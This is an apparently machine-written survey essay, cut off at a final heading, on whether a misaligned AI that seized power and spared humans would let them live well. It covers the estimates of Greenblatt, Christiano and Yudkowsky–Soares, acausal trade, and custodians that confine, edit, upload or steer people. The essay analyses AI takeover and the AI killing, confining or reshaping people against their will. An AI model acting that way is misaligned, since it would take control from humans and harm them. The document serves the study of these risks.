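# Whether a misaligned AI that spared humans would let them live well or only keep them alive

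## What staying alive requires and what living well requires

Researchers in AI safety call an AI *misaligned* when its aims differ from what its developers intended and from what people want. In a *takeover*, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, so that no government, army or company can overrule them. Most writing about takeover deals with whether anyone would survive, and a smaller body of work deals with how the survivors would live. A *custodian* is an AI that holds all power and keeps some or all humans alive, whatever its reasons and however it treats them. It decides where people live, what they eat, whom they meet and whether they have children, or lets them decide some of these things themselves.

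The question goes back at least to 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a magazine profile of a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) asked Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research at MIT, about machines that slip out of human control. The article quotes Minsky as answering that people would then survive at the machines' sufferance, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The quotation may not be genuine. In a study of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Muehlhauser (2016) found the article full of errors (it calls Alan Turing "Ronald") and cited a historian's account of a long rebuttal in which Minsky denied quotations attributed to him. Minsky later said that a different quotation, a forecast of human-level machines within three to eight years, was made up, but it is unclear whether he also disowned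 the line about pets. Whether or not he said it, the line leaves open how well people would live, since pets live anything from very well to very badly, and some philosophers would add that even a well-kept pet is not free.

### Whether there would be survivors

Researchers disagree sharply about whether a misaligned AI would spare humans. Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people, averaged over the ways it might go. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. About 15 of the 25 percentage points come from industrial growth. AIs that expand their factories and power supply without limit might boil the oceans or take the planet apart, killing people as a by-product. The rest comes from killing during the takeover itself, when an AI that is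 not yet secure may gain by removing opponents, and from AIs that actively want people dead or altered. In a later comment, Greenblatt was somewhat more pessimistic, putting the chance that industrial growth kills most people, or does something about as bad to them, at perhaps 35%. His earlier figure was 25% for a high fraction of people dying.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would end humanity. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", though they don't claim complete certainty. Their reason, which they repeat in their resources for the book's fifth chapter, is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI that pursues its own ends has no use for them. They discuss scenarios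 with survivors mainly to explain why such scenarios are unlikely and why most of them would still be catastrophes.

Neither estimate is much help in judging how survivors would live. Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI rewires their brains to approve of it or turns them into very different people without their informed consent, but he does not count living conditions. He notes that an AI with only a tiny motive to keep humans alive might destroy the biosphere and house them in a shelter, and his figures would include everyone in that shelter as a survivor.

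### Subsistence

*Subsistence* is the food, water, warmth, shelter and medical care that keep a person alive. Political philosophers have listed these needs because they debate whether people have a right to them. Nickel's *Poverty and rights* quotes the philosopher Henry Shue's definition: unpolluted air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. Rivera's *Subsistence Rights* (2011) gives nearly the same list and notes that subsistence rights aim at people's basic welfare "rather than their flourishing".

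A custodian could measure every item on the list in litres, calories or degrees and deliver it through a hatch. A person could have all of these things while locked in a room alone, under constant observation and with nothing to do.

### The five further goods

*Flourishing* means a life that also has community, freedom of movement, meaningful activity, reproduction and privacy. The best-known list of such goods is probably the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's ten "central human capabilities", which puts nourishment and shelter on the same list as freedom of movement and choice in reproduction (Nussbaum 2007). Her other headings include affiliation, play and control over one's environment (Levine, *Introducing the Capabilities Approach*). The last of these covers political participation, property and the chance to seek work, according to The Penn Gazette's report on a lecture she gave in 2004.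 Four of the five goods in the definition above have obvious counterparts on Nussbaum's list. Privacy is not one of her ten headings, but it belongs on any list for people kept by an AI that could watch them all the time.

Levine points out that every entry on Nussbaum's list takes the form "being able to" do or have something. A government or an AI custodian provides such abilities largely by leaving options open. Levine also criticises Nussbaum for making the state ultimately responsible for the whole list. That criticism would no longer hold under an AI custodian, because no other body would have the power to secure anything on the list.

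*Community* is life among other people, with attachments one has formed for oneself and some say in how the group is run. It requires the custodian to keep enough people alive and within reach of one another, and to tolerate what they do together, which may include fighting or conspiring. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one custodian that separates humans so that they cannot kill each other. Such a custodian would provide subsistence well, perhaps better than any human society has.

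*Freedom of movement* is the ability to go from place to place, and to leave, without asking permission. It needs the most space of the five. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take more of an AI's resources than keeping physical humans alive, though still probably less than a billionth of what it could eventually reach. The AI would also have to accept accidents and the chance that people wander up to machinery it cares about.

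*Meaningful activity* covers work, play, study and any other project whose result depends on the person who does it. It requires few material resources, but a custodian that can do everything faster and better has to leave some things for people to do, and let them fail.

*Reproduction* means having and raising children, and deciding whether and when to do so. Sterilisation would violate that choice, and so would forced breeding of the kind zoos arrange for rare species. Reproduction is also the only good that can require more and more resources, since each generation may be larger than the last.

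*Privacy* means having a part of life that nobody observes. It would require almost no material and might even save some, because the AI would run fewer sensors. But an AI able to see everything would have to refrain from looking and tolerate not knowing what people are planning.

| Good | Matter and energy | Space | Restraint | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | Food, water, heat, medicine | A shelter | Almost none | Almost none |
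| Community | Little, once enough people are alive | Room to gather | Letting people choose their company | Violence, conspiracy |
| Freedom of movement | A habitable world outside the shelter | The most of any good | Leaving routes open | Accidents, access to machinery |
| Meaningful activity | Tools and materials | Some | Leaving real tasks to people | Failure, injury |
| Reproduction | Grows with the population | Grows with the population | Leaving the choice to parents | Numbers that nobody planned |
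| Privacy | Almost none | Walls | Not watching | Plans made out of sight |

The entries are rough judgements, but the pattern does not depend on any one of them. Subsistence depends almost entirely on material resources. The other goods, with movement and reproduction as partial exceptions, mainly require the AI to show restraint or tolerate risk. This matters because the usual argument for human survival is that keeping people alive takes so few resources that even a weak motive would be enough. A good life takes more energy than bare survival, though both amounts are tiny beside what such an AI would command. But an AI could use a thousand times more energy on each person and still confine them, because restraint does not depend on how much energy it provides.

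Uploading shows the same thing more clearly. An *upload* is a human mind copied from the brain and run on a computer, and Greenblatt suggests that keeping humans only as uploads might take as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources. A simulated landscape needs no land, so uploads would need almost none of the space listed in the table. The AI would still have to show just as much restraint, and privacy may be harder to secure because the AI runs the hardware on which the person thinks.

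An AI that cares little about people would probably find it easy to leave them alone, but only while the world outside remains habitable. If industrial growth has ruined the air and the oceans, people need a managed shelter to survive, and whoever runs it decides who lives beside whom and which doors open. The way of keeping people alive that takes the fewest resources therefore also lets the custodian control most of the other things they need to live well.

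*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly summarizes several such arrangements from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In the "Zookeeper" scenario, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The "Benevolent Dictator" enforces strict rules that most people regard as a good thing. The "Protector God" intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. None of these scenarios requires anyone to go hungry. They differ mainly in how much the AI interferes and whether people notice, and the "Protector God" raises the possibility that people might have a feeling of control without actually having it.

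### Why a custodian would keep people at all

How much restraint a custodian shows presumably depends on why it keeps people. Three motives recur in the literature.

One is *slight concern*, which is enough regard for humans to spend a tiny share of resources on them. Greenblatt means a share between a billionth and a trillionth, which the AI would keep spending on humans even after learning what else it could buy. A reader of his post objected that weak preferences don't usually work this way. Someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that this describes a weak preference between options, not the kind of caring he means, and that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Even if he is right, how well people live would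 depend on what the AI cares about. Concern that people continue to exist would be satisfied by the first row of the table, while concern for what they themselves want would extend to the other rows.

A custodian might also value humans because it is curious about them or expects to learn from them. That would give it a reason to keep them alive, but not obviously to keep them happy or even conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with drives a little like curiosity and conservationism, which preserves a version of humanity that it has edited to suit itself. They compare it to conservation-minded humans who would edit child-killing mosquitoes out of nature if they could.

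Or the AI might want to satisfy *some measure of human welfare*, such as years lived, wishes granted or satisfaction reported. Such an AI could provide for people generously, but people could score well on the measure without living well. An AI that maximises reported satisfaction, for example, could alter the reports or the brains that produce them. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that flourishing people will exist only if the AI cares about exactly that, so they would not accept a measure that is merely close to it.

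Greenblatt thinks some other power, such as an alien civilisation that the AI later meets, would likely be willing to compensate it for keeping humans alive. He gives trade somewhat more weight than the AI's own kindness, perhaps 60% to 40%. An AI that spared humans for trade would not need to care about them, and the buyer's motive would matter instead of its own. One commenter on his post doubted that the buyers would be after human freedom. Some might want humans to have a star system to themselves and run their own affairs, but others might prefer a pristine copy in stasis, or "a pretty nice zoo" run for the buyers' own purposes.

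## The case that a slightly kind AI would let people live well

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks that a misaligned AI could easily care about people a little, and that a little might be enough. He argued this in online exchanges with Soares, in reply to the claim that an AI would be so indifferent to humans that it would kill them just to use their atoms. He still put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at about 50%, and thought handing the world over to AI would probably be a mistake even without those deaths.

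Christiano uses *kindness* to mean caring whether weaker beings that already exist get what they want. Soares calls this *pseudokindness* because he thinks the ordinary word has too many other connotations. An AI that instead wanted the world to contain happy creatures might replace people with something easier to please. Like Greenblatt, Christiano measures this kind of concern as a share of the AI's resources. He is interested in shares large enough that the AI would make a trivial effort for people, but too small for it to make any real sacrifice.

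### Why an AI might care a little

The argument starts from humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. Christiano thinks humans would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting what weak beings want, although they also eat many of those beings. He calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would pay far more than that to preserve the environment, to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. The millionth is a guess, but the argument would still work if it were a thousand times too high.

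Human preferences are also messy, and Christiano thinks messy preferences make some kindness more likely. If a mind wants many things for unrelated reasons, each is another chance for it to be a little kind. Suppose a mind has a thousand preferences that arose independently, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a concern for weaker beings. The chance that at least one is such a concern is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If all thousand came from a single source, so that either all or none were kind, the chance would be only one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, but in this example the chance of kindness depends heavily on whether the preferences are varied and only loosely connected. Nobody knows whether a superhuman AI's preferences would be like that.

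Training is another reason to expect some kindness from an AI. Developers train a language model to imitate human writing, including the writing of kind people, and then reward it for behaviour that people like, which makes being kind to humans a very good strategy during training. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reply that an AI could act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a good outcome for humanity. Christiano agrees that training might produce something other than kindness, but he objects to treating that as nearly certain, because kindness evolved in humans without anyone aiming for it.

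The counterargument Christiano found most convincing was that training could also remove kindness. Evolution shaped people before they were very clever and had little time to reshape them afterwards, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. Christiano accepts that an AI would eventually stop being kind if it trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap. But a willingness to spend a trillionth of one's resources on others is hardly a handicap, so ordinary training would do almost nothing to remove it.

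The argument also depends on how little an AI would give up by sparing people. Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a very weak preference for their survival or their deaths could decide what it does. He thinks opposing arguments could lower the chance that an AI is even slightly kind to 50% or somewhat less, but that an estimate near zero "seems like a joke".

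### Asking people what they want

An AI that kept people well fed in a locked shelter would be consistent with the argument so far. Whether people would live well depends on how a slightly kind agent would help them.

Soares thinks an AI could try to satisfy human preferences and still produce a future that people would hate. Christiano replied that ordinary people consult those they want to help, and try something else if the recipients strongly dislike the proposed help. He allows that some utilitarians might impose help that its recipients consider as bad as murder, but he regards this as a peculiarity of utilitarians. He also imagined humans about to meet a weaker species. The creatures are very alien, but they can communicate clearly, their preferences are about as coherent as human ones, and humans have no reason to kill them. One creature hopes that the humans will let them carry on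 with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is sure that the humans will remake their society in a way as bad as killing them. Christiano thinks the first creature has the better case, because in practice respecting someone's preferences often involves "autonomy and self-determination and respect for their local preferences".

This is why, on this argument, people would have freedom as well as food. A helper that asks people what they want doesn't need a correct theory of human flourishing, because they can tell it what it doesn't know. They can say that they want company if it houses them in separate rooms, or ask it to stop if it watches them all day. They can ask for all five goods that flourishing adds to subsistence, and a helper that drops unwanted help already shows much of the restraint those goods require.

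Others in the discussion went further and treated leaving people alone as the natural starting point. Vladimir Nesov suggested that the simplest version of pseudokindness is strict non-intervention, in which the AI seals off people with their surroundings, gives them a fixed allowance of computing power and lets them run indefinitely. Another participant said that someone worried about harming aliens by granting their wishes could decline to give them new powers. A third pointed out that nice people don't try to be as nice as possible. If that is right, weak concern might be better for human freedom than strong concern, because an AI that cared intensely about people would have more reason to improve them, while one that cared a trillionth as much might settle for giving them some space.

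Christiano was defending the claim that people wouldn't end up with something they considered as bad as death, which is weaker than the claim that they would live well. He says an AI could avoid that outcome without working out anyone's *extrapolated volition*, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Keeping people in a comfortable zoo would avoid it too. An AI that asks people what they want would plausibly give them more than a zoo, but that is a further inference, and it depends on the AI helping in the way Christiano describes.

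A custodian might also restrict people for reasons unrelated to helping them. Asking people what they want corrects mistakes about their wishes, but an AI that confines people because it fears what they would do outside already knows they want to leave. If it cares about them only enough to give them a trillionth of its resources, that concern may not outweigh its fear. A custodian can also ask sincerely but have little to offer. People who must choose between two shelters may get the one they prefer and still have little freedom of movement.

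It is also unclear whether an AI would see humans as beings it should consult. Humans can answer questions, as the creatures in the thought experiment can, which puts them in a better position than most animals. But people can care for a tree without consulting it, and a reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought that a vastly more intelligent agent might respect human agency more as people respect the agency of trees than as they respect that of dogs.

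### "Alive and happy" for less than a millionth

Greenblatt's shorter version of the argument includes living conditions from the start. He thinks keeping a reasonable fraction of humans "alive and happy" would probably take less than a millionth of a misaligned AI's resources, and that the argument also works at a billionth. Because so little would be needed, he considers it plausible that an AI with absolute power would treat people reasonably well, for example by letting them live out full lives. It might do so out of slight concern for them or for the sake of trade.

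Trade here includes *acausal trade* as well as deals with aliens that the AI meets. In acausal trade, parties that cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. In Christiano's example, humans somewhere else who kept control of their AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had really just taken over couldn't be certain that it wasn't in such a simulation, and it could qualify for the reward by sparing humans, which would take few of its resources. Christiano suspects that reasons of this sort matter more than kindness itself. Soares and Yudkowsky reject these reasons, and Christiano complains that they have never given a plausible argument for rejecting them.

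In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt roughly estimated a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He estimated a 75% chance that trade would give them an incentive to spend that much, assuming that they care about such trade and that nobody pays more for a different outcome. Another commenter, who accepted the general shape of the argument, put the chance of an AI caring even a little for any of these reasons at no more than 10–15%. That commenter gave only about 1% to preferences acquired in training, reasoning that developers who could instil real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover. Christiano, by contrast, expects traces of kindness to appear without anyone aiming for them.

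These odds, like Greenblatt's estimates of deaths, leave out living conditions, but his exchange with a reader about uploading shows why he expects survival and happiness to go together. He thinks much of an AI's effort to keep humans alive would come from wanting to fulfil their preferences in a form they would recognise. It therefore seems natural to him that the AI would have a rule against uploading people who regard it as death, especially as keeping their bodies alive would take only slightly more resources. The reader had imagined an AI that also cares about what people want but, instead of leaving the decision to them, overrules those who object because it knows what they would want after a month's thought. Greenblatt's definitions leave some room for this, since he doesn't count an upload without consent as death if the person would be fine with it on reflection.

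Greenblatt also raises a practical problem that seems to be a bigger obstacle to humans living well than to their survival. People and organisations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities that differ from the rest of their work, even when it would take very few resources. He mentions this as a reason an AI might never get round to saving humans, though he thinks this is unlikely and that an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might be better placed to attend to small things. An AI could perhaps set up food and shelter once and leave machines to run them, but to let people live well it would have to keep asking them what they want and changing the arrangements when they complain.

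### What the human case can show

Both versions rely on a single example, humans, as evidence that intelligent minds can be kind. Critics compare this inference to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Any species could notice some quirk of its own and conclude that its AI would share it. Christiano accepts that it would be a mistake to expect AIs to like art because humans do, since humans would be asking about art only because they happen to like it. But he argues that any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind to it, even if the species itself is not kind, so humans are not asking about kindness only because they happen to be kind.

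A single example can then be strong evidence that kindness is not extremely rare, though it does little to show how common it is. Suppose someone thinks it a billion times more likely that only one mind in a trillion is kind than that half of all minds are. A randomly chosen mind then turns out to be kind. That observation is 500 billion times more likely if half of all minds are kind, so the odds become 500 to 1 in favour of that view. But the same observation is only ten times more likely if half of all minds are kind than if a twentieth are.

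The calculation also assumes that humans and AIs are drawn from the same pool, which Yudkowsky denies. As Christiano summarises his view, human kindness came from several accidents (people needed to trade favours, they modelled others by empathy, they had religions that preached morality), so evolved aliens have perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and AIs built by present methods have almost none. Christiano replied that a long list of causes weakens the case for humans being exceptional, because the sum of many independent factors varies less from species to species, relative to its size, than any one of them does. With ten equal factors, the relative spread is about a third of what it is for one. He added that one could write a similar list for AIs, starting with their training on human text. One participant who broadly shared Yudkowsky's view said they had raised their estimate for aliens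 somewhat above 5% in response, but still expected AIs to lack kindness.

The sharpshooter objection has more force against the step from survival to a good life. Every species has reason to wonder whether its AI will kill it, but asking before helping and respecting autonomy are features of how humans help, at least when they behave well, and Christiano picked them out by looking at humans. Soares similarly said that he could imagine many minds wanting to grant wishes within a budget, but was much more sceptical that they would do right by people in an intuitively reasonable way. The best reply is probably that an AI that learned about help from human writing would have encountered human ideas of consent and autonomy many times, so it would be less strange for it to help in a human way than for an alien to do so. The step from survival to a good life therefore depends more heavily on training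 than the step to survival does.

Human kindness is also uneven. One critic noted that it depends on whom people count as part of their group, and that people have often shown none to anyone else. Another imagined a planet whose inhabitants want to build an AI that will turn them all into paperclips, including their children, and predicted that many humans would demand a violent intervention. Humans may therefore stop respecting what others want when those wants are most alien to them, and humans could be very alien to an AI.

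If an AI can pick up a trace of human kindness, it might also pick up traces of worse motives. A reader asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to protecting the weak couldn't have another trillionth devoted to enjoying arbitrary power over them. The reader thought death might be preferable to the result of such a mixture. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, but he thought spite much less likely in AIs than in humans, because he couldn't see what an AI would gain from it during training. The reader suggested that spite might still arise from training AIs against one another or from a failed attempt to teach them justice.

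Christiano's 50% chance of billions of deaths already includes some cases of this kind. It also includes wars between AIs, and cases where AIs care about people but fail to coordinate on sparing them. The other 50% covers every outcome in which billions don't die, and he never said how much of that 50% consists of futures worth living in.

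## The case that slight concern would miss what people need

Soares and Yudkowsky think an AI could care a little about people and still give them a terrible life. Christiano focuses on how much an AI would care, and asks whether it would spend as much as a trillionth of its resources on people. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that the kind of concern matters too. They think few kinds would lead an AI to give people a life they want, and that spending more resources on people would not fix the other kinds.

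Soares accepts part of Christiano's case. He says that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks pseudokindness is underdefined, and that many ways of defining it lead to nothing good.

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the post that set off much of his exchange with Christiano, Soares argues that wanting others to get what they want is a human value. People may hope that an ant queen fulfils her desires, but that doesn't make her wish them well. Soares would welcome a future full of alien minds having fun in ways he could barely understand, but he fears that AIs won't share the human interest in other minds being satisfied.

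### Some human values, or all of them at low weight

People who hope for a slightly nice future may be picturing an AI that has all human values but gives them very little weight. Such an AI might spend nearly everything on a project of its own. Once extra resources no longer improved that project, it would use the rest according to its human values, and people would get a small future with nothing important missing. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI with only some human values is different. The difference is like that between a modest but complete diet, which people can live on, and an unlimited supply of food without vitamin C, which still gives them scurvy.

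Their example is an AI that has every human value except a preference for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it for ever. Suppose it scores that day at 100 and the next best at 99.9. Someone who likes variety would give up a tenth of a point for a change, but this AI would count any other day as a loss. Ordinary lives contain some novelty even when nobody plans it. A powerful optimiser would remove that novelty as soon as doing so improved the score on something else.

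An AI that valued people's friendships, travels, projects and children, but had no notion of privacy, might leave them less privacy than they have now. It would watch everyone all the time if that let it supply those other goods slightly better.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the novelty case is plausible, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost surely have stopped the AI before it acted on the mistake. The example shows that a near miss can be disastrous, but not how often near misses happen. They expect misses partly because of how evolution shaped humans. According to a Lawfare review of their book, they point out that humans crave ice cream and Doritos even though evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce, and think training for niceness could go wrong in a similar way. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky applies this idea unevenly. Yudkowsky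 accepts that human kindness lasted when people's circumstances changed, yet he expects similar pressures on an AI to produce only the equivalent of ice cream.

### Seven ways to give free people what they want

Humans pick up odd preferences from whatever they come across. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a decent chance that some reader will bring forty-one stones home because of a parable in their book. They suspect this tendency is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and tribal ancestry, and that AIs won't have it. But for the sake of argument, they suppose an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. They list seven things it might then do.

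The AI might grant any wish within a small limit on energy and matter, with no safeguards. People would have more freedom than anyone has ever had, until someone wished for humanity to be destroyed. Granting that wish would end both subsistence and all five goods that make up flourishing.

The AI could prevent this by keeping people apart and granting each person's wishes separately. People would then lose community, the freedom to go where others might be, and the ordinary way of having and raising children, though they would at least have complete privacy from one another. Yudkowsky and Soares expect all but the most cautious and thoughtful to ruin their minds or lives with badly chosen wishes, so most people would probably lose meaningful activity too.

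Or the AI might build a small habitable world and fulfil all the preferences people seem to have, including spiteful and vengeful ones that they might have outgrown in time. Such a world could contain all five goods, although nobody could travel far. But the AI would help anyone who wanted to hurt others, and the victims would lose whichever goods their enemies chose to take.

An AI might also govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. People could have friends, journeys, families and private lives as far as those values allow. But they would lose one part of community, a say in how the group is run. They would also lose one kind of meaningful activity, because no reformer could succeed. If an AI had frozen the values of 1720, it would presumably still be upholding slavery.

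If the AI let humanity change but steered the changes towards its own strange tastes, people might not notice anything wrong for a long time. They would first lose meaningful activity, that is, projects whose results depend on the people who carry them out, because the AI would be deciding what humanity became. The AI would probably have to watch people closely to steer them, so they would lose their privacy too. Whether they kept community, movement and children would depend on what the AI wanted them to turn into.

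The AI might instead be wrong about who counts as a person. If it gave nearly equal weight to all life forms, it would make the world ideal for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Humans might then lose any of the five goods that got in the way.

In the last example, the AI decides it can't spare much matter for humans. It digitises everyone's brains, puts them in a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first uploads to master the environment become its dictators and, because they don't die as dictators on Earth do, they rule "until the stars die out". They could take all five goods from everyone else by controlling whom people meet, where they go, what they do, whether new minds come into being and what stays private.

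In several of these cases, people suffer because the AI holds back. A custodian would have to know when to protect people from one another and when to leave them alone. This is a problem for the strict non-intervention that Nesov suggested. He himself noted that a closed world can also be destroyed from within, as humanity may be about to show by building AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these examples "aren't predictions". They expect that no AI will start down this path, and that if one did, it would take a much weirder route. They think such cases don't occur to most people because people normally deal with other humans, who share an enormous number of their values without anyone noticing.

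However, a long list of forms of slight concern that would be bad for people doesn't show that an AI's concern is likely to take one of them. Waiters could misinterpret a request for a glass of water in countless ways, but they rarely do. How likely each form is depends on what an AI learns from human writing and from training, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer no way to compare how likely the forms are.

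### How other preferences change a good one

An AI that had acquired the right preference would still have all its other preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with conservationists who would edit nature. People who want to preserve nature also dislike suffering, and some insect larvae chew tunnels through living flesh. With enough power, people might eliminate such larvae, or at least make them give their victims an anaesthetic, and they would still think of themselves as conservationists.

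Soares had made the same comparison in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he said that an AI acting like these conservationists would end up with a facsimile of humanity. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly like humans, but he doesn't count building an optimised facsimile as sparing people. Others might therefore see some of what Soares calls death as survival in a badly altered form.

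Spending only a tiny share of resources on humans does nothing to prevent such edits. Soares says he might pay five dollars for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if he could spend the same five dollars on satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. Similarly, an AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for humans could spend all of it on the version of humans it liked best.

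This is a problem for one of Christiano's arguments. He thinks a mind with many loosely connected preferences is more likely to have a kind one, but such a mind also has more preferences that could interfere with the kind one. Suppose an AI has one kind preference and 999 others, each with an independent 1% chance of affecting what the AI wants humans to be like. On average, about ten of them would, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 23,000. These figures are invented, and a preference that affects humans might require only a trivial change. Even so, an AI with more preferences is less likely to have kindness as the only one that concerns humans.

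One participant in the discussion was confident of having exactly the preference at issue, respect for what existing weak agents want. The participant cited a feeling of moral obligation to respect "the artistic intent of bacterial genomes", and added that all bacteria should survive and go vegan. The example illustrates Soares's point well, because the participant's concern for bacteria included a wish to change how they live.

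Some human attachments seem to resist this kind of editing. A commenter who shares Soares's worry said that someone who loves their country's culture, and could rewrite every detail of it, would probably end up with something unrecognisable, but that most people with godlike power wouldn't want to take their friends apart and rebuild them to be more pleasing. The commenter doubted that an AI would care about humans as people care about friends, because culture has put heavy pressure on human ideas of mutual care, and developers can't correct an AI's values as precisely. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that caring about people in a way they can verify is useful in human society because they can often tell who doesn't really care. After a takeover, humans couldn't make a custodian worse off for not really caring.

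Another participant was less worried about edited humans, and expected that people would still be people in the ways that matter even if an AI heavily optimised them to suit its own idea of what is valuable about them. That seems possible for some edits, such as removing a susceptibility to cancer, which might leave people as free and sociable as before. But an AI might equally remove their wish to leave the place where it keeps them.

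### Whether concern for living people would last

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, makes a separate argument. He finds it plausible that an AI of roughly human ability would value the considered preferences of beings that exist now, but he doesn't expect that concern to last once the AI becomes far more capable and thinks harder about it. He thinks "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference" are all confused concepts that a better understanding of the world would probably replace.

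He compares this to the loss of belief in gods. A person from a pre-modern society might be dismayed that later generations do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Those generations no longer think these concepts describe anything real, but they haven't become callous, and they may still enjoy the stories, as Habryka does. An AI might come to regard human preferences similarly, without feeling that it had abandoned any of its values.

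Habryka suggests two forms the AI's concern might take after such reflection. The AI might extend its kindness to all the minds that could exist, in which case those alive now would have no special claim. He thinks he would probably reach that position himself. Or the AI might be kind to an idealised human that few living people resemble. For a language model, he speculates, this could be a mind much better than any person at producing internet text. In both cases, the AI might replace living people with something it preferred instead of keeping them alive.

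Christiano replied that this amounts to a claim about what humans would conclude after long reflection, and he doesn't believe that they would give up 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures. Greenblatt also found it implausible. He could imagine deciding that resources would be better spent on something other than himself, though partly because he would already accept that today. He would probably still want to keep people alive if they don't want to die. He added that many agents will make trades or binding commitments before they finish reflecting, so a preference that wouldn't last could still greatly affect what happens. For example, an AI might commit early to leaving people alone.

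The AI might also protect its concern for people. In the thread under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a participant argued that agents don't put themselves through a process if they can predict that the result will horrify them, so an AI with anything like kindness would steer its reflection towards something recognisably kind. Habryka answered that he expects the outcome to horrify him, not the AI. He gave the example of people who have reasoned their way to the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, whose reasoning horrifies him but evidently didn't horrify them.

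Habryka's answer depends on the AI differing from humans in what it values or how it reflects. An AI that cared about people and thought about its values as humans do would presumably be alarmed by the same things. His argument is therefore strongest if the AI's concern had a slightly wrong form from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a similar view, and mostly don't expect even a suitable preference to survive once an AI starts reflecting and modifying itself.

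### Objections, and agreement one step at a time

Christiano's main reply to Soares was that a helper can notice when people object to its help and try something else. This deals with some of the supplement's examples, since people would object to being separated, or to the AI enforcing the values of the 2020s after they had outgrown them. But it doesn't deal with the unguarded wishes, because people make those themselves, or with development that the AI steers, because people may come to approve of where it leads them.

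Soares answered that he was less worried about help that its recipients dislike than about creatures with rather inconsistent preferences who "endorse each step of the chain" and end up somewhere they would not have chosen at the outset. Suppose a man asks his custodian for an artificial companion, and a month later asks it to make the companion slightly more agreeable. After a hundred such requests, all of them granted, he finds other humans too tiresome to visit. He meant every request and would object to none of them now, but he might not have made the first if he had seen where they would lead.

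Soares also pointed out that many teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power. He thought that simply doing what people want can easily ruin them, by giving them power before wisdom. He also asked what a pseudokind AI would do with a baby, and whether it would let the baby grow older. A baby can't answer questions about its future, so asking people what they want can't settle how to treat babies.

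An AI that sets out to satisfy preferences therefore has to settle which preferences count. It might go by what people do, what they say, what they would decide after an hour's thought and a talk with friends, or their extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want with more knowledge and thought. Soares thinks an AI would need to aim for something like this last option for things to go well. He accepts that a superhuman AI could work out what people would want on reflection, but doubts that it would care about that version of their wishes instead of one of the others.

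Christiano and Soares may both be right, because Christiano's standard was only that people avoid an outcome they consider as bad as death. The man with the agreeable companion is surely better off than if the AI had killed him, which meets that standard, but he has still lost one of the goods of a flourishing life.

Another participant doubted that asking people what they want differs from extrapolating their wishes as much as Soares thought. Someone who cares about an alien's preferences can also care about how the alien would want those preferences to develop, since that is another preference. On this view, doing right by someone means doing what they would mean by "doing right by them". A custodian that cared in this way could show people where their requests were likely to lead before granting the first one. It would need foresight, which a superhuman AI would have, and enough interest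 in people to warn them about their own wishes.

Before the exchange, Soares had guessed that pseudokindness could take so many forms that people would mostly end up dead rather than warped into something unrecognisable. By the end he was moving towards the view that a randomly misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, because preferences about existing agents might be a common result of random drives. He thought this argument plausibly supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000, but he hadn't decided how much higher to go. He also mentioned an AI that confines people and then, within those limits, gives them power before they have wisdom. Another participant already thought survivors would probably face outcomes like these, unless trade with distant civilisations that do care about extrapolated volition improved matters. The later supplement doesn't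 go far in this direction, since Yudkowsky and Soares still expect an AI not to care about people at all.

### A common form of concern or a rare one

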